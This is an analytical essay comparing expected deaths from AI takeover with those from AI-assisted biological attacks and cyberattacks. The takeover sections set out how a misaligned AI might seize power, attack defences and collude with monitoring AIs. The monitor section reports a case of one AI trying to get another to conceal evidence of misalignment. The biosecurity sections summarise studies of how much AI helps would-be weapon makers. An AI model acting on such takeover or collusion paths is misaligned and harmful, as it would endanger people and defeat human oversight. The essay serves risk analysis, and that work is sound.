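John Clark Levin, who shares part of Greenblatt's approach, thinks a toll anywhere near half of humanity is unlikely because he expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back desperately, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to spare some of them but not enough to avoid killing the others.

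Levin also argues that defences tend to hold for a while and then collapse. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until patients overwhelm them, and then the toll can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres follow if it loses. Similarly, armed forces, power grids and supply chains might contain a hostile AI early on, or they might fail together and leave people with no protection.

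His third argument is an analogy with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Levin says the comparison is loose. It probably overstates the chance of everyone dying, because passengers share one fuselage while humanity is spread over a planet. Researchers writing in Scientific American began a study of extinction risk with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. This was only their starting point, but the airliner analogy doesn't account for those traits.

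Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or is reduced to a tiny number of survivors in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89.

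On that reading, a takeover that kills hardly anyone doesn't count as a takeover. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the expected toll of a takeover would fall to about 70% (33 ÷ 47). With 20 points, it would be about 58%, not far from Greenblatt's revised figure. Much of the apparent gap between Levin's and Greenblatt's figures may therefore come from how takeover is defined. Levin's overall expected toll, which doesn't depend on the definition, is 33% of humanity, or about 2.7 billion people, though he gives no deadline.

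Clustering at the extremes doesn't by itself raise the expected toll, either. An even chance that everyone dies or nobody does averages 50%, the same as if half of humanity were certain to die. The expected toll depends on how likely each extreme is, and some people who expect extremes think survival is the more likely one. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the species is more likely than not to survive past 2100, perhaps with a probability of 80% or more. His estimate covers more than violent takeover, and the species could survive even if billions of people died. But he also suspects that most people would feel fairly comfortable with the new arrangement.

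### Whether human coups are a guide

Greenblatt puts the toll for the seizure of power at 25%. He would put it higher, but he was moderately persuaded by a comparison with coups, which usually kill a very small fraction of a country's people. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, studied 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and reports that just under half involved any deaths. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening. Plotters who need everyone else to stay out of the fight have good reason to avoid mass killing.

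De Bruin's explanation of why some coups turn violent makes the comparison less reassuring. Coups against military rulers are less bloody than coups against civilian dictators, because military rulers can better judge whether the plot will succeed. They also tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to cling to it. People facing an AI would probably find it hard to judge the strength of an opponent unlike any they had met, and they would not know what surrender might bring.

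Several commenters objected that plotters spare people because they want a country to rule, while an AI would have no use for subjects. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either. But those rulers have to sell their minerals abroad, and a massacre could bring sanctions, whereas an AI with its own factories wouldn't need workers or customers.

Greenblatt's better reply is about timing. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the AIs gain power gradually. Killing many people early would only have provoked a response, and by the end, killing them barely affected the AIs' prospects. The most dangerous period may therefore come in between, when AIs can manage without people but can't yet safely ignore them.

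During that period, killing people could be easier than guarding them. If an AI had enough computing power to process 10 million billion tokens (fragments of words) in six months, watching all 8 billion people around the clock would leave it about five tokens per person per minute, hardly enough to follow a conversation. Watching only the most capable tenth would allow about fifty. An AI might also gain from provoking a nuclear war if enough robots and factories survived, although Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

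Conquest is a deadlier precedent than a coup. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the example of the British colonisation of Australia, where technologically stronger settlers seized land, reshaped ecosystems and devastated Aboriginal populations whose interests they treated as negligible. The settlers wanted land more than subjects, which makes the case closer to the industrial expansion Greenblatt describes than to a palace coup. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) combined several sets of past events that might resemble an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction, and estimated an expected degree of AI control over the world far higher than the chance of human extinction. That counts against assuming that control would automatically mean extinction. But he calls the exercise rough, and because it compares control only with extinction, it can't rule out takeovers that kill billions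 and leave survivors.

### When the deaths would come

An estimate of deaths over the next decade depends on how soon after a takeover people would die. The Redwood Research notes count extinction if a takeover causes it within 300 years, but set no deadline for the 50% death toll. When a commenter on the survey post asked about this, Greenblatt replied that he had imagined most of the deaths coming within a few years, though full extinction might take much longer.

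The difference affects comparisons with other forecasts. Shlegeris's 35% and Greenblatt's 25% together imply about a 9% chance of extinction, but that extinction could come centuries after the takeover. Hubinger's figure of over 10%, which Axios also reports, looks only slightly higher but is a much stronger claim, because everyone would have to die by 2036.

Greenblatt's broad definition of death also covers scanning someone's brain and running the result as software, unless the person consented or would accept it on reflection. A commenter objected that an AI might store such copies and never run them. Greenblatt agreed that this would count as death, but he expects that an AI that made copies would run them if it had any motive to. He also said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would barely change his numbers.

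The strictest ten-year count would include only deaths from the seizure itself:

0.35 × 0.25 × 8.3 billion ≈ 0.73 billion

Greenblatt's 25% strictly applies only to takeovers where industry doesn't cause extinction. But the seizure of power comes before any such extinction, so it is reasonable to use 25% for every takeover. The result is half of the original 1.45 billion. The share of the other half that falls within the decade depends on when the takeover happens and how quickly the remaining deaths follow. The table below shows expected deaths by the end of the decade if all the remaining deaths come a fixed time after the takeover.

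| Delay before the remaining deaths | Takeover equally likely at any time in the decade | Takeover equally likely at any time in its second half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 billion | 1.45 billion |
| Three years | 1.23 billion | 1.02 billion |
| Five years | 1.09 billion | 0.73 billion |
| Ten years or more | 0.73 billion | 0.73 billion |

A delay of a few years fits Greenblatt's reply and his view of how fast industry run by AIs would grow. He thinks sparing the Earth and expanding mostly in space would set an AI back less than three years, and probably less than one, which makes sense only if the whole expansion is very quick. The bottom row is for readers who expect AIs to need a decade or more to build enough robots and factories.

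Takeover still accounts for 0.73 billion expected deaths, but human-driven sources would match that if they killed 8.75% of humanity in expectation, half as much as before. A war that would kill 30% of humanity would match it at a probability of about 29%, down from 58%. If the chance of takeover is 10%, the seizure alone accounts for about 208 million expected deaths, and a human-driven event that would kill a tenth of humanity would match that at a probability of 25%. If the chance of takeover is 3%, the same event would need a probability of only 7.5%.

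Over ten years, the toll of the seizure matters more than what happens to the oceans, and Greenblatt's 25% could be too high or too low. AIs that take over soon are likely to be weaker than ones that take over later, and he expects weaker AIs to kill more people. At Shlegeris's 35% probability of takeover, a toll of 40% would mean about 1.16 billion expected deaths from the seizure. If the seizure went more like a typical coup and killed 1% of humanity, the figure would be only 29 million. A human-driven event that would kill 10% of humanity would then need a probability of 3.5% to account for as many expected deaths.

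## Deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks

Of the three human-driven sources of mass death, biological attack seems to worry AI companies most. In July 2026, Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* reported that almost all the AI leaders its writers questioned in private named the same danger, a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Dario Amodei is most concerned about biological weapons because they could be so destructive and are hard to defend against. In June, he and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for more safeguards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026).

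Such fears don't show which risk accounts for more expected deaths. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely. It also cites a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons, would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a disaster that killed nobody could qualify. If the catastrophe killed a million people, the 12% chance would amount to 120,000 expected deaths, compared with 1.45 billion for a 35% chance of takeover.

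### Two estimates of the annual risk

The largest study so far of what specialists expect is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025). The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The median specialist said 0.3%. The institute also asked how this would change if AI passed various tests. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at working out why laboratory experiments had failed. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

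OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, according to the institute's own summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most respondents had thought AI would not reach it until after 2030. Taken literally, the specialists' answers imply that their estimate for 2028 should already be 1.5%.

The specialists also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from tricking models into giving dangerous help and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

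*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, instead models attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model starts with the number of people who have a given level of training, then estimates how many of them could do the laboratory work, how many of those would get past the practical obstacles, and how many would try in a given year. The last two steps estimate the chance that a release becomes an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people, which Righetti puts at about 20%, and the number who would die.

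Righetti applied the model to a future AI that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. About eleven times as many people can make a virus, but the risk rises only sevenfold because the model assumes the people who gain the ability are less inclined to use it than trained biologists. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, expected deaths would reach about 52,000 a year.

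All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 deaths is 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed his model, and their median estimates were similar or a little lower, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. But the reviewers had read his draft before making their estimates, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. The model also isn't independent of the institute's survey, since Righetti worked on both and used the survey's answers as one of his sources.

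### The break-even point

By the median specialist's figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a large epidemic, or about 0.12 extra expected epidemics over ten years. To match the 1.45 billion expected deaths from takeover, each of those epidemics would have to kill about 12 billion people on average, more than everyone alive. Even if the whole 1.5% annual chance were attributed to AI misuse, including epidemics that people would have caused without AI, each would have to kill almost 10 billion.

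A lower takeover estimate makes the comparison much closer. The table below again assumes that a takeover kills half of humanity. The last column uses the specialists' forecast with safeguards, in which AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic, or 0.01 expected epidemics over the decade.

| Probability of takeover | Expected deaths from takeover | Deaths per epidemic needed to match it | The same, with safeguards |
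|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.45 billion | 12 billion (impossible) | 145 billion (impossible) |
| 10% | 415 million | 3.5 billion | 42 billion (impossible) |
| 3% | 125 million | 1 billion | 12 billion (impossible) |
| 1% | 42 million | 350 million | 4.2 billion |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 35 million | 415 million |

COVID-19 killed about 20 million people over three years. For someone who puts the chance of takeover at 1%, the average AI-assisted epidemic would have to be about 17 times as deadly as COVID-19 for biological attacks to match takeover in expected deaths. At 0.1%, an epidemic less than twice as deadly would be enough. Counting only deaths from the seizure of power itself lowers the threshold, but not enough to change the comparison much. At a 35% chance of takeover, the average epidemic would have to kill about 6 billion people instead of 12 billion.

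In Righetti's model, biological attacks fall much further behind takeover in expected deaths. He estimates an extra 12,000 expected deaths a year, or 120,000 over the decade, which takeover would match at a probability of only 0.003%. In the version with new viruses, the top of his range is about 985,000 deaths a year, or just under 10 million over the decade, which takeover would match at about 0.24%.

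### How much AI helps

Both estimates depend on uplift, which is how much an AI system's help increases a person's ability to cause harm. Uplift is large in tests done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. AI working alone often did even better. On one virology test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

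Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of their safeguards off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

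The trial doesn't rule out some uplift. So few people finished that it could hardly have detected a modest effect, and those with AI tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Righetti, who helped run the trial, adds in a post for METR (2026) that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

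More recent work suggests that the result is already out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis for the biosecurity group SecureBio done with researchers at RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so inexperience in the lab was only part of the reason people failed. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. A repeat of the trial with current models would probably find more uplift, but neither paper can show how much more.

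The trial tested novices, but most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about sophisticated attackers. A disgruntled virologist already has most of the necessary skills, and a little help might be enough. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists scored 64% on planning tasks with AI and 37% with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. There is still no comparable evidence from lab work. Righeti says researchers should start designing laboratory trials with experts now, but that they will be much harder to run.

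The laboratory result changed forecasts only slightly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after the result came out. The median respondent had expected 27% of the people with AI to finish, more than five times the true figure. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their definition included accidents and outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage without killing 100,000 people, so the chance of an attack that deadly should be lower still.

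That 0.3% is also a reason to distrust the earlier 1.5%. AI had passed the virology test months before Parry and colleagues began their survey, yet their respondents gave roughly the figure that the 2025 specialists had given for a world in which AI had not passed it. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but people may overestimate how alarming they will find a capability once it arrives.

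The forecast would rise again if AI helped novices much more. Respondents put the annual risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that a quarter of novices succeeded with AI, against 5% without it, and at 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. The 1.3% figure is one percentage point above their estimate for a 5% success rate. Over a decade, that adds 0.1 epidemics, close to the 0.12 used in the table. So even strong evidence of uplift would not change the break-even points much, provided the forecasters are right about how many people would use the ability.

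### Rare epidemics with enormous tolls

The weakest part of the case for ranking biological attacks far below AI takeover is the estimate of deaths per epidemic. A forecast of epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people does not distinguish between one that kills 200,000 and one that kills 2 billion, but the larger one adds 10,000 times as much to expected deaths if the two are equally likely.

Righetti's headline figures also understate the average. In his model, an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people, and 0.15% of that is 3,750. The published figure is 2,000 because it is the median of many simulations with different assumptions, and a few simulations with very high tolls raise the mean well above it. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), his published ranges imply a mean about four times the median. AI would then add about 50,000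 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000. In the version with new viruses, it would add about 200,000 a year, or 2 million over the decade. Even then, a 0.05% probability of takeover would account for as many expected deaths.

Medians hide disagreement between forecasters in the same way. Before the trial results came out, the middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, a two-hundredfold range. If, for illustration, the most worried quarter gave 5% on average, the group's average would be above 1.25%, more than four times the median.

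A bigger problem is that the model largely leaves out the epidemics that could change the ranking. Righetti based his death tolls on natural pandemics. Most of the historical estimates he reviewed imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but much of it comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such epidemics, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He then assumed a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for known viruses, and up to 100 million for new ones. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would cause more than eight times as many deaths as the top of the higher range.

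Suppose that some of the 0.12 extra AI-assisted epidemics would be as deadly as a takeover, killing half of humanity, and the rest would kill comparatively few people. To match the expected deaths from a 1% chance of takeover, one in 12 of the extra epidemics would have to be of the deadlier kind. The share would have to be one in four to match a 3% chance, and five in six to match a 10% chance. The epidemics could not match a 35% chance, because even if every one killed half of humanity, they would account for only about 500 million expected deaths.

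One in 12 is a high share by historical standards. Righetti notes that survey respondents, especially the specialists, gave epidemics with more than 100 million deaths a far lower probability than the record of natural pandemics would suggest, so they seem to think deliberate epidemics are less likely than natural ones to grow that large. They may think that a virus that could kill so many is harder to make than an ordinary one. Superforecasters are generally more sceptical than biorisk specialists about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament.

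Recent work on AI-designed viruses does not yet suggest otherwise. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes the successful ones as close relatives of natural viruses. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) doubts that they count as novel, because the researchers had given the model extra training on the virus it was imitating, but still wants this line of research to stop.

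But past pandemics may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Natural selection changes pathogens a little at a time and doesn't aim to kill people, whereas an engineer could make many changes at once. The record of past attacks is also a weak guide. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Most terrorists want publicity or political concessions. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have no use for a small attack, so they wouldn't appear in the record until a large one was possible.

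An attacker who had made one dangerous pathogen could also release it several times, or make others. Righetti points out that terrorism tends to come in waves, with one attack inspiring the next, so a first success could raise the chance of more. His model also multiplies willingness to attack by ability. Raising the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who would try to one in a million leaves them below 33,000, but doing both takes them above 100,000. Still, more attacks alone would be unlikely to cause as many expected deaths as takeover. At 2.5 million deaths each, it would take about 17 epidemics in ten years to match the expected deaths from a 1% chance of takeover, and people would surely respond with vaccines, surveillance and restrictions long before there had been that many.

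### Who would carry out an attack

Specialists disagree about which attackers matter most, partly because they are thinking of different sizes of attack. One biosecurity specialist's rough breakdown of catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity, leaving aside AI as an attacker, is as follows:

| Source | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and other non-state attackers | 80% | 65–95% |
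| State weapons programmes | 15% | 5–25% |
| Accidents by well-meaning scientists | 5% | 1–10% |

The specialist admits that these figures rest mostly on intuition. The reasoning is that many people would be willing to cause a catastrophe, and AI could give more of them the means. Amodei makes the same argument in an essay that Transformer quotes, writing that if enough malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". But American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year and biological attacks remain extremely rare, so having the skill to carry out an attack evidently doesn't make people want to.

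In Righetti's model, AI could change who is most likely to attempt an attack. On his central figures, people with doctorates in laboratory biology now account for about 70% of expected attempts, although they are a tiny fraction of the people in the model. Once AI has taught more graduates to do the work, the share from people with doctorates falls to less than a fifth, and science graduates account for about 60%. The experts who worry about a disgruntled virologist may therefore be right about today's attackers, and Amodei may be right about those a few years from now.

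Unlike lone attackers, states have laboratories, trained staff and time. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter instead. AI companies' safeguards and DNA screening would therefore not remove the risk from state programmes, and Righetti's model does not include that risk.

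States have a strong reason not to release a contagious weapon, because it could infect their own people, but the Soviet programme still worked on genetically engineered smallpox. The specialist who assigned 15% of the risk to states thinks that more than four-fifths of that 15% would come from accidental or unauthorised releases, which leaves less than 3% of the total risk for deliberate use by governments. Deaths from deliberate use would probably occur during a major war, and should be counted as either war deaths or biological deaths, but not both.

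The GovAI model's omission of states therefore matters less than its assumptions about death tolls. If non-state attackers carry 80% of the risk and states 15%, including states would raise the estimate by about a fifth. If states carried as much risk as all the attackers in the model combined, the estimate would double. Neither change would come close to closing the gap with takeover, since even a 1% chance of takeover implies several hundred times as many expected deaths as Righetti's estimate of 120,000 extra deaths.

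### Whether biology is half of the risk

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum examined whether biological catastrophe might make up about half of all catastrophic risk from AI. It used forecasts from the website Metaculus, in which the probabilities for different causes of a global catastrophe added up to 132%. The extra 32 points might mean that some catastrophes would count under two causes. The post's guess was that about half of the 27% for biology would also count as an AI catastrophe, which would make biology almost half of the AI total. The post described this share as suspiciously high and noted that the excess could simply come from different people answering different questions.

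A commenter rejected any figure near half. They thought few people would be skilled enough in the near term to use AI to make a much worse weapon, and a pathogen ten times worse than natural diseases seemed very implausible to them. They also thought a superintelligent AI could kill people in so many ways that there would be no reason to single out biology. Another commenter wondered which of those ways would work better than releasing pathogens and then attacking the survivors.

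Both could be right, because they are discussing different attackers. A misaligned AI might well use a pathogen, but the people it killed would count as takeover deaths. Suppose, again only for illustration, that pathogens caused half of all deaths in AI catastrophes, and that AIs acting for themselves were responsible for four-fifths of those deaths. Human biological attacks would then account for a tenth of the total. The specialist who attributed 80% of human-driven biological risk to non-state attackers also allows that AIs, if counted as possible attackers, might account for more risk than terrorists, states and careless scientists combined.

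## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

If a terrorist released a pathogen, governments and companies could use the best AI systems to defend against it, but if a misaligned AI released the same pathogen, those systems might be among the attackers. Much of the case for ranking takeover above misuse depends on this difference and on how much AI helps defenders at all.

Scholars of war call the relative cost of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of the term, including how tempting it is to attack and how much damage attacks do. Damage matters most when counting deaths,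 because attacks can be cheap and numerous without killing anyone.

### Software and bodies

The balance can change simply because both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this with a model of software flaws. An attacker and a defender search the same program at random, and the attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed:

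usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

If the program has ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker does best when each side finds half of them.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders gain sooner if AI tools tend to find the same flaws, because attackers then know of fewer flaws that defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions. An attacker can concentrate its forces on gaps in the defense until armies are large enough for the defender to cover the whole front.

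They show that the pattern will appear if four conditions hold: fully covering a weak point stops attacks there, the defender can eventually cover every weak point, the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because a ship can't fill all the air around it with interceptors. If each interceptor has a one-in-five chance of missing, increasing both missiles and interceptors from ten to 100 raises the average number of hits from two to 20.

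Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that pathogens are more like missiles than like software. A program has a finite number of flaws, and its developer can send a fix to every copy at once. Defenders against a pathogen have to make a vaccine, ship it and inject it into as many as 8.3 billion people one at a time, and it might not work against the next pathogen. The list of possible pathogens is also far too long for defenders to work through.

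Commenters on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) also contrast software with biology. One says that defenders with even a short lead can patch every flaw that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, can find. Another agrees that defence wins in software, except when attackers trick people, but says that nobody knows whether it wins in biology. An attacker could target ecosystems as well as humans, so there is far more to defend.

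The contrast is weaker in practice, because a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organisations that invest in defence. A small hospital with no security staff could remain in the phase that favours attackers long after a large bank has left it.

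### Deaths from cyberattack

Cyberattacks could kill people by cutting off power, water or medical care. Newman says in *Cybersecurity and AI* that restraint by states currently limits attacks on critical infrastructure, but AI may soon let groups without that restraint carry out large and sophisticated attacks.

Even so, these attacks probably add little to expected deaths. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one kills ten million people in the next decade, far more than any cyberattack has killed so far. That is one million expected deaths, the same number as from a takeover probability of about 0.024%. To match even a 1% chance of takeover, the attack, still at a 10% chance, would have to kill about 415 million people.

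Engineers can often restore a damaged system before most of the people who depend on it die. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds that when attacks are very cheap, a defender does best to spend all its extra money on responding faster. In one case, this cuts the attacker's expected time in control of the system by about 60% and the defender's total costs by more than a third. Cyberattacks are probably more dangerous as part of a war or a takeover, where they can disable the people and machines that would otherwise respond, but those deaths would be counted under the war or the takeover.

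### Barak's computing-power argument

Barak has a more general reason to expect defenders to win. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he treats an attack as a game between two players. Standard game theory assumes that both know every available move and have unlimited ability to calculate. But a much more intelligent player could predict most of what its opponent would do and use moves the opponent had never thought of. His argument then runs as follows:

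1. Intelligence scales with computing power.
2. Responsible actors can have far more computing power than bad ones.
3. They use it wisely.
4. Many kinds of conflict therefore come to favour defence against bad actors.

Barak puts the first three as conditions. He thinks AI will probably favour defenders in cybersecurity, but is less sure about biological weapons.

The history of AI provides good evidence that more computing power produces more capable systems, but it is less clear that the more capable side wins every contest. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop. The better searcher has a lasting advantage in finding software flaws, whereas making a pathogen requires a certain level of ability, which attackers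 keep once they reach it, even if defenders are more capable.

Where being better does matter, a large advantage in computing power could be decisive. In the model with ten flaws, if the defender finds three flaws for every one the attacker finds, the attacker can expect at most about 0.8 usable flaws, compared with 2.5 when both sides find the same number.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken this advantage without removing it. Attackers still need chips to run them, and others control most computing power. But the best open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so attackers can get any given level of dangerous ability within months of its first appearance. Barak largely accepts this, and regards a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time for building other defences.

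Open-weight models also let attackers avoid being watched. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that detection is more important than refusal, because an attacker has to get around refusals only once but has to avoid detection with every question. If a company had a 5% chance of noticing each dangerous question, somebody who asked 50 would have about an 8% chance of escaping notice. Somebody who runs a model on their own computer faces no such risk. They would still have to obtain materials and equipment, so the best remaining chance of catching them may be when they order DNA.

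Refusals give defenders time, which is much more useful in software than in biology. A company with a six-month lead could find and fix many flaws before attackers had a comparable model, but no government could refit ventilation in most buildings in that time. Barak notes that governments took radical steps against COVID-19, including stay-at-home orders. A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* thinks the United States is less prepared now than before the pandemic, because people have lost trust in health authorities and budgets have fallen.

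The essay argues that AI could help attackers even if it never answers a dangerous question. If AI compresses a century of biological research into a decade, people will learn sooner how to make an extinction-level pathogen, and governments will have less time to prepare. One reader objected that this assumes AI speeds up biology but not the work of managing its risks. That is a fair objection to the claim that defence must fall behind, but much of the work of protecting people from disease involves construction, manufacturing and politics, which AI may speed up less than research.

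An attacker who needs to succeed only once is a problem even for defenders with better tools. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker can still expect to find about ten that the defender missed. If any one of those could cause a catastrophe, the defender has to be almost perfect. This is less of a problem in biology, because an attacker has to get through design, production and release without failing or being caught, and people can still limit an epidemic after it starts.

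Barak's argument is therefore strong for software over the next ten years and much weaker for biology.

### When the AI is the attacker

Barak's conclusion is about bad actors with less computing power than everyone else. If the attacker is a misaligned AI that a leading company built, it may already be running on the computers that were supposed to give defenders their advantage. Responsible people would still own those computers but would no longer control them.

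In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies worked together, they could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. He thinks a balance of power between companies and governments would not help if the AIs on every side joined forces, because the contest would then be between AIs and humans.

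An AI would also be harder to stop than a human after its first attack. Someone who releases a virus can usually do little when governments restrict travel and scientists start work on a vaccine, and the police may well catch them. A misaligned AI with many copies could watch the response and then attack the vaccine factories, the power supply or the survivors. Levin's argument that defences tend to hold for a while and then collapse seems more plausible when the attacker is such an AI.

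Such an AI might also be running the defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models how AI can help a cyberattacker by strengthening attacks and by making the other side's defences less effective. The potential loss from the second effect is zero when the defender has no AI defences, and grows as the defender invests more in them. This suggests that heavy spending on AI defence could be worth very little if the defensive AI shared the attacker's goals.

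Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, add that a defensive AI has to obey the law. A rogue system could copy itself onto any server it hacked and hire people with stolen money, while a company's defensive system might have no right to act outside its clients' networks. Barten and Martin concede that defenders would have some advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. They worry more that a rogue system could take over by winning in a single area, such as control of a weapon of mass destruction, even if all other defences held.

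### Whether other AIs would stay loyal

The balance between attackers and defenders looks much less bleak if some powerful AI systems still work for humans. In the comments on *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak defends using one copy of a model to monitor another. If three monitors each miss 20% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss less than 1%. But adding monitors doesn't help if they collude with the system they are watching.

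A commenter replied that METR's report describes attempts by one AI to get another to conceal evidence of misalignment. Barak answered that people know about such incidents because monitoring caught them. His answer is reasonable evidence about current systems, although the record would not include any successful concealment. He says his argument would be weaker if models started to show the same long-term goals in every role, or if companies replaced many separate copies with one system that remembers everything and talks to everyone.

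AIs from different companies might be less likely to collude, but they might not be very different. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Abram Demski argues that even thousands of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences could agree to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

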